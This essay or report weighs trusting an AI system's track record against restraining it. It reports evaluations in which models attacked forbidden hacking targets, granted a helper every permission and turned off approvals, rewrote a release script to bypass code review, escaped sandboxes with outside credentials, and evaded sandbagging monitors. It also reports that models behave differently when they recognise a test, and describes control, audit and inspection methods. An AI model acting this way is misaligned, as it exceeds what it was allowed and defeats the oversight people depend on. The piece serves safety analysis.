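The Hugging Face attack also reflected behavior that is common in certain settings, rather than a rare accident that a longer record of ordinary work would have revealed. OpenAI later built a test from some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises central to the incident, and added an easier target that the model had no permission to attack. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55% of trials. At that rate, five trials would have had a 98% chance of exposing a problem that a million everyday conversations might have missed.

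GPT-6 Astra never attacked the forbidden target and looked far safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in that test. But it looked more dangerous than Sol in a related test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where someone seemed to have left the internet connection on by accident. Astra carried out malicious actions against targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives later figures of 29% for Astra and 6% for Sol, from runs with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off.

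AISI can't yet tell to what extent Astra acted this way because it realised the targets were fake. If that was the only reason, the result would be weaker evidence of how Astra behaves in real situations. But AISI notes that in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated and then went beyond their assignment. An AI system that behaves badly only when it thinks its environment is simulated can still cause harm if it is mistaken.

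### Permissions that widen with experience

A company could give an AI system little power at first and more as its record grows. If the company accepts an average loss of $1 per task, then under the rule of three it could risk $1,000 on each task after 3,000 clean tasks and $100,000 after 300,000.

Promoting a system after enough clean tasks works if its failure rate is fixed. A system whose behavior depends on the stakes may behave well until the opportunity is large enough, and each promotion brings it closer to that point. The company can reduce the risk by starting a new count at each level, since 3,000 clean tasks with $1,000 at stake are weak evidence about tasks with $100,000 at stake. It can also limit the damage while the new count is short, for instance by making payments reversible for a week, and use the record to decide when to lift the limit.

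OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra inside the company. The model had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and its use was then restricted for a period before wider release. Monitors checked everything it did with tools and could alert people with the power to stop it. In an earlier case, OpenAI replayed situations in which an internal model had misbehaved and found that new safeguards caught considerably more of its misconduct. It judged everything they missed to be of low severity, but catching failures a company already knows about is easier than catching new ones.

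Graduated permissions also fail if the system can expand its own permissions. In OpenAI's simulation, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper to fix failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every available permission in three connected systems and turned off approval for individual actions. In another case, a safeguard allowed releases only from reviewed code, and Astra rewrote the release script to make an exception. Such cases were rare, with 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, but they are the ones that matter for graduated permissions.

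Simple rules help most when a system's own judgement is poor. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with and without instructions to ask the user before certain actions, such as making a purchase. The instructions cut the share of tasks with harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. But a model can ignore an instruction, so the rule doesn't bind it the way withholding a password would.

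### Outside evaluators, safety cases and legal duties

Outside evaluators can produce a record that the developer doesn't control, but they depend on the developer for access, and the model may notice that it is being tested. Apollo, for example, couldn't see GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it had to compare Astra with an older model. OpenAI lists sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly after it notices a test, among the things that can invalidate an evaluator's results. Even valid results don't bind anyone unless someone is required to act on them.

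A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can rest on the system's good conduct or on the claim that the system couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. OpenAI plans to base its safety cases partly on adversarial audits, in which other AI agents search for situations that make a model misbehave. These audits have already caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. A thorough audit that finds no misbehavior is better evidence than a clean record on the same number of routine tasks, because it gives a system that behaves well only under some conditions more chances to misbehave.

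The evidence for containment also has weaknesses. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 situations inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the situations, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. That is a large improvement, but in more than 50 cases only a stronger sandbox would have stopped the model. The agents that reached Hugging Face also escaped from a setting that OpenAI had considered secure.

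The arguments from conduct and containment are stronger together than either is alone. But a system that has decided to misbehave will look for gaps in its containment, so the two tend to fail together. If each fails once in 1,000 tasks, both are likely to fail together more often than the once in a million expected if the failures were independent. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic accepts its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, so it intends to keep parallel lines of argument.

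Legal duties bind people and companies rather than the AI system. If an operator must pay for the damage its system does, the operator has a reason to limit the system's permissions before any record exists, and a court doesn't need to know whether the system was conditional or unreliable. Liability works less well when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Requiring approval before release can prevent harm, but the regulator would have to rely on the same tests that models increasingly recognise.

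### Record or restraint

Those who favour trusting the record can point out that restraints hinder AI systems every day, and that most of those systems would have behaved anyway. OpenAI warns that its extra security checks on Astra can slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computers against attack. Anthropic's safeguards on Fable 5.2 block most biology research tasks, even though they produce about 55% fewer blocks overall than the previous version's did. Anthropic says this reduction did not weaken the safeguards. Nobody can write a rule for every task in advance. Restraints also depend on records, since people trust a sandbox partly because nothing has yet escaped from it.

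If an AI system behaves well only when observed and never slips under observation, no record can expose it. Binding can still limit the harm it does, because a system without access to a company's bank account can't empty the account. Binding also doesn't require anyone to notice a breach and respond to it. These advantages seem decisive when the damage would be irreversible, because removing a restraint on the basis of a record means risking a first failure. For mistakes that people can find and undo, the evidence from deployment simulation suggests that a record is a good guide.

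### Looking inside the model

Inspection could provide evidence of whether a system is conditional, even if it never slips. Suppose an internal test flags 80% of conditional systems and 10% of reliable ones. If a system has a 50% chance of being conditional, passing the test lowers that chance to 18%, whereas no number of clean tasks could lower it.

A model's chain of thought is the easiest thing to inspect, but it is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating reasoning. When told to underperform on a test without being caught, Astra could evade monitors designed to detect this. Researchers therefore also look at the numbers inside a model as it runs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used simple statistical classifiers called probes, which could tell test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models. The probes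 were far from perfect, though. They counted as successful if they ranked a test prompt above an ordinary one in just over 70% of pairs.

Researchers can also suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested and see how it behaves. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model mentioned tests much less and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so test recognition explained only part of its improvement. Anthropic suspects that noticing a test simply reminds the model of its ethical principles, and the company found no sign that the model wanted to fool the evaluator. Suppression also led to moderately more misbehaviour in a later model, according to a system card quoted in a forum thread started by Ivanov.

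This is probably the most useful thing inspection now offers, because it estimates how a model would act if it didn't know it was being tested. The results are less useful when developers publish only how often recognizing a test affects the model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's reviewers linked test recognition to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic says little about whether those choices were better or worse than what the model would otherwise have chosen.

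The 80% and 10% in the example are also assumptions, and nobody knows the real figures. To measure them, researchers would need systems they knew were conditional. They can build some, as Qi and colleagues did with Hacker Opus, but a system that became conditional by accident might differ internally. If a developer trained a model until the internal test stopped flagging it, the training might have removed the signal without changing the conduct.
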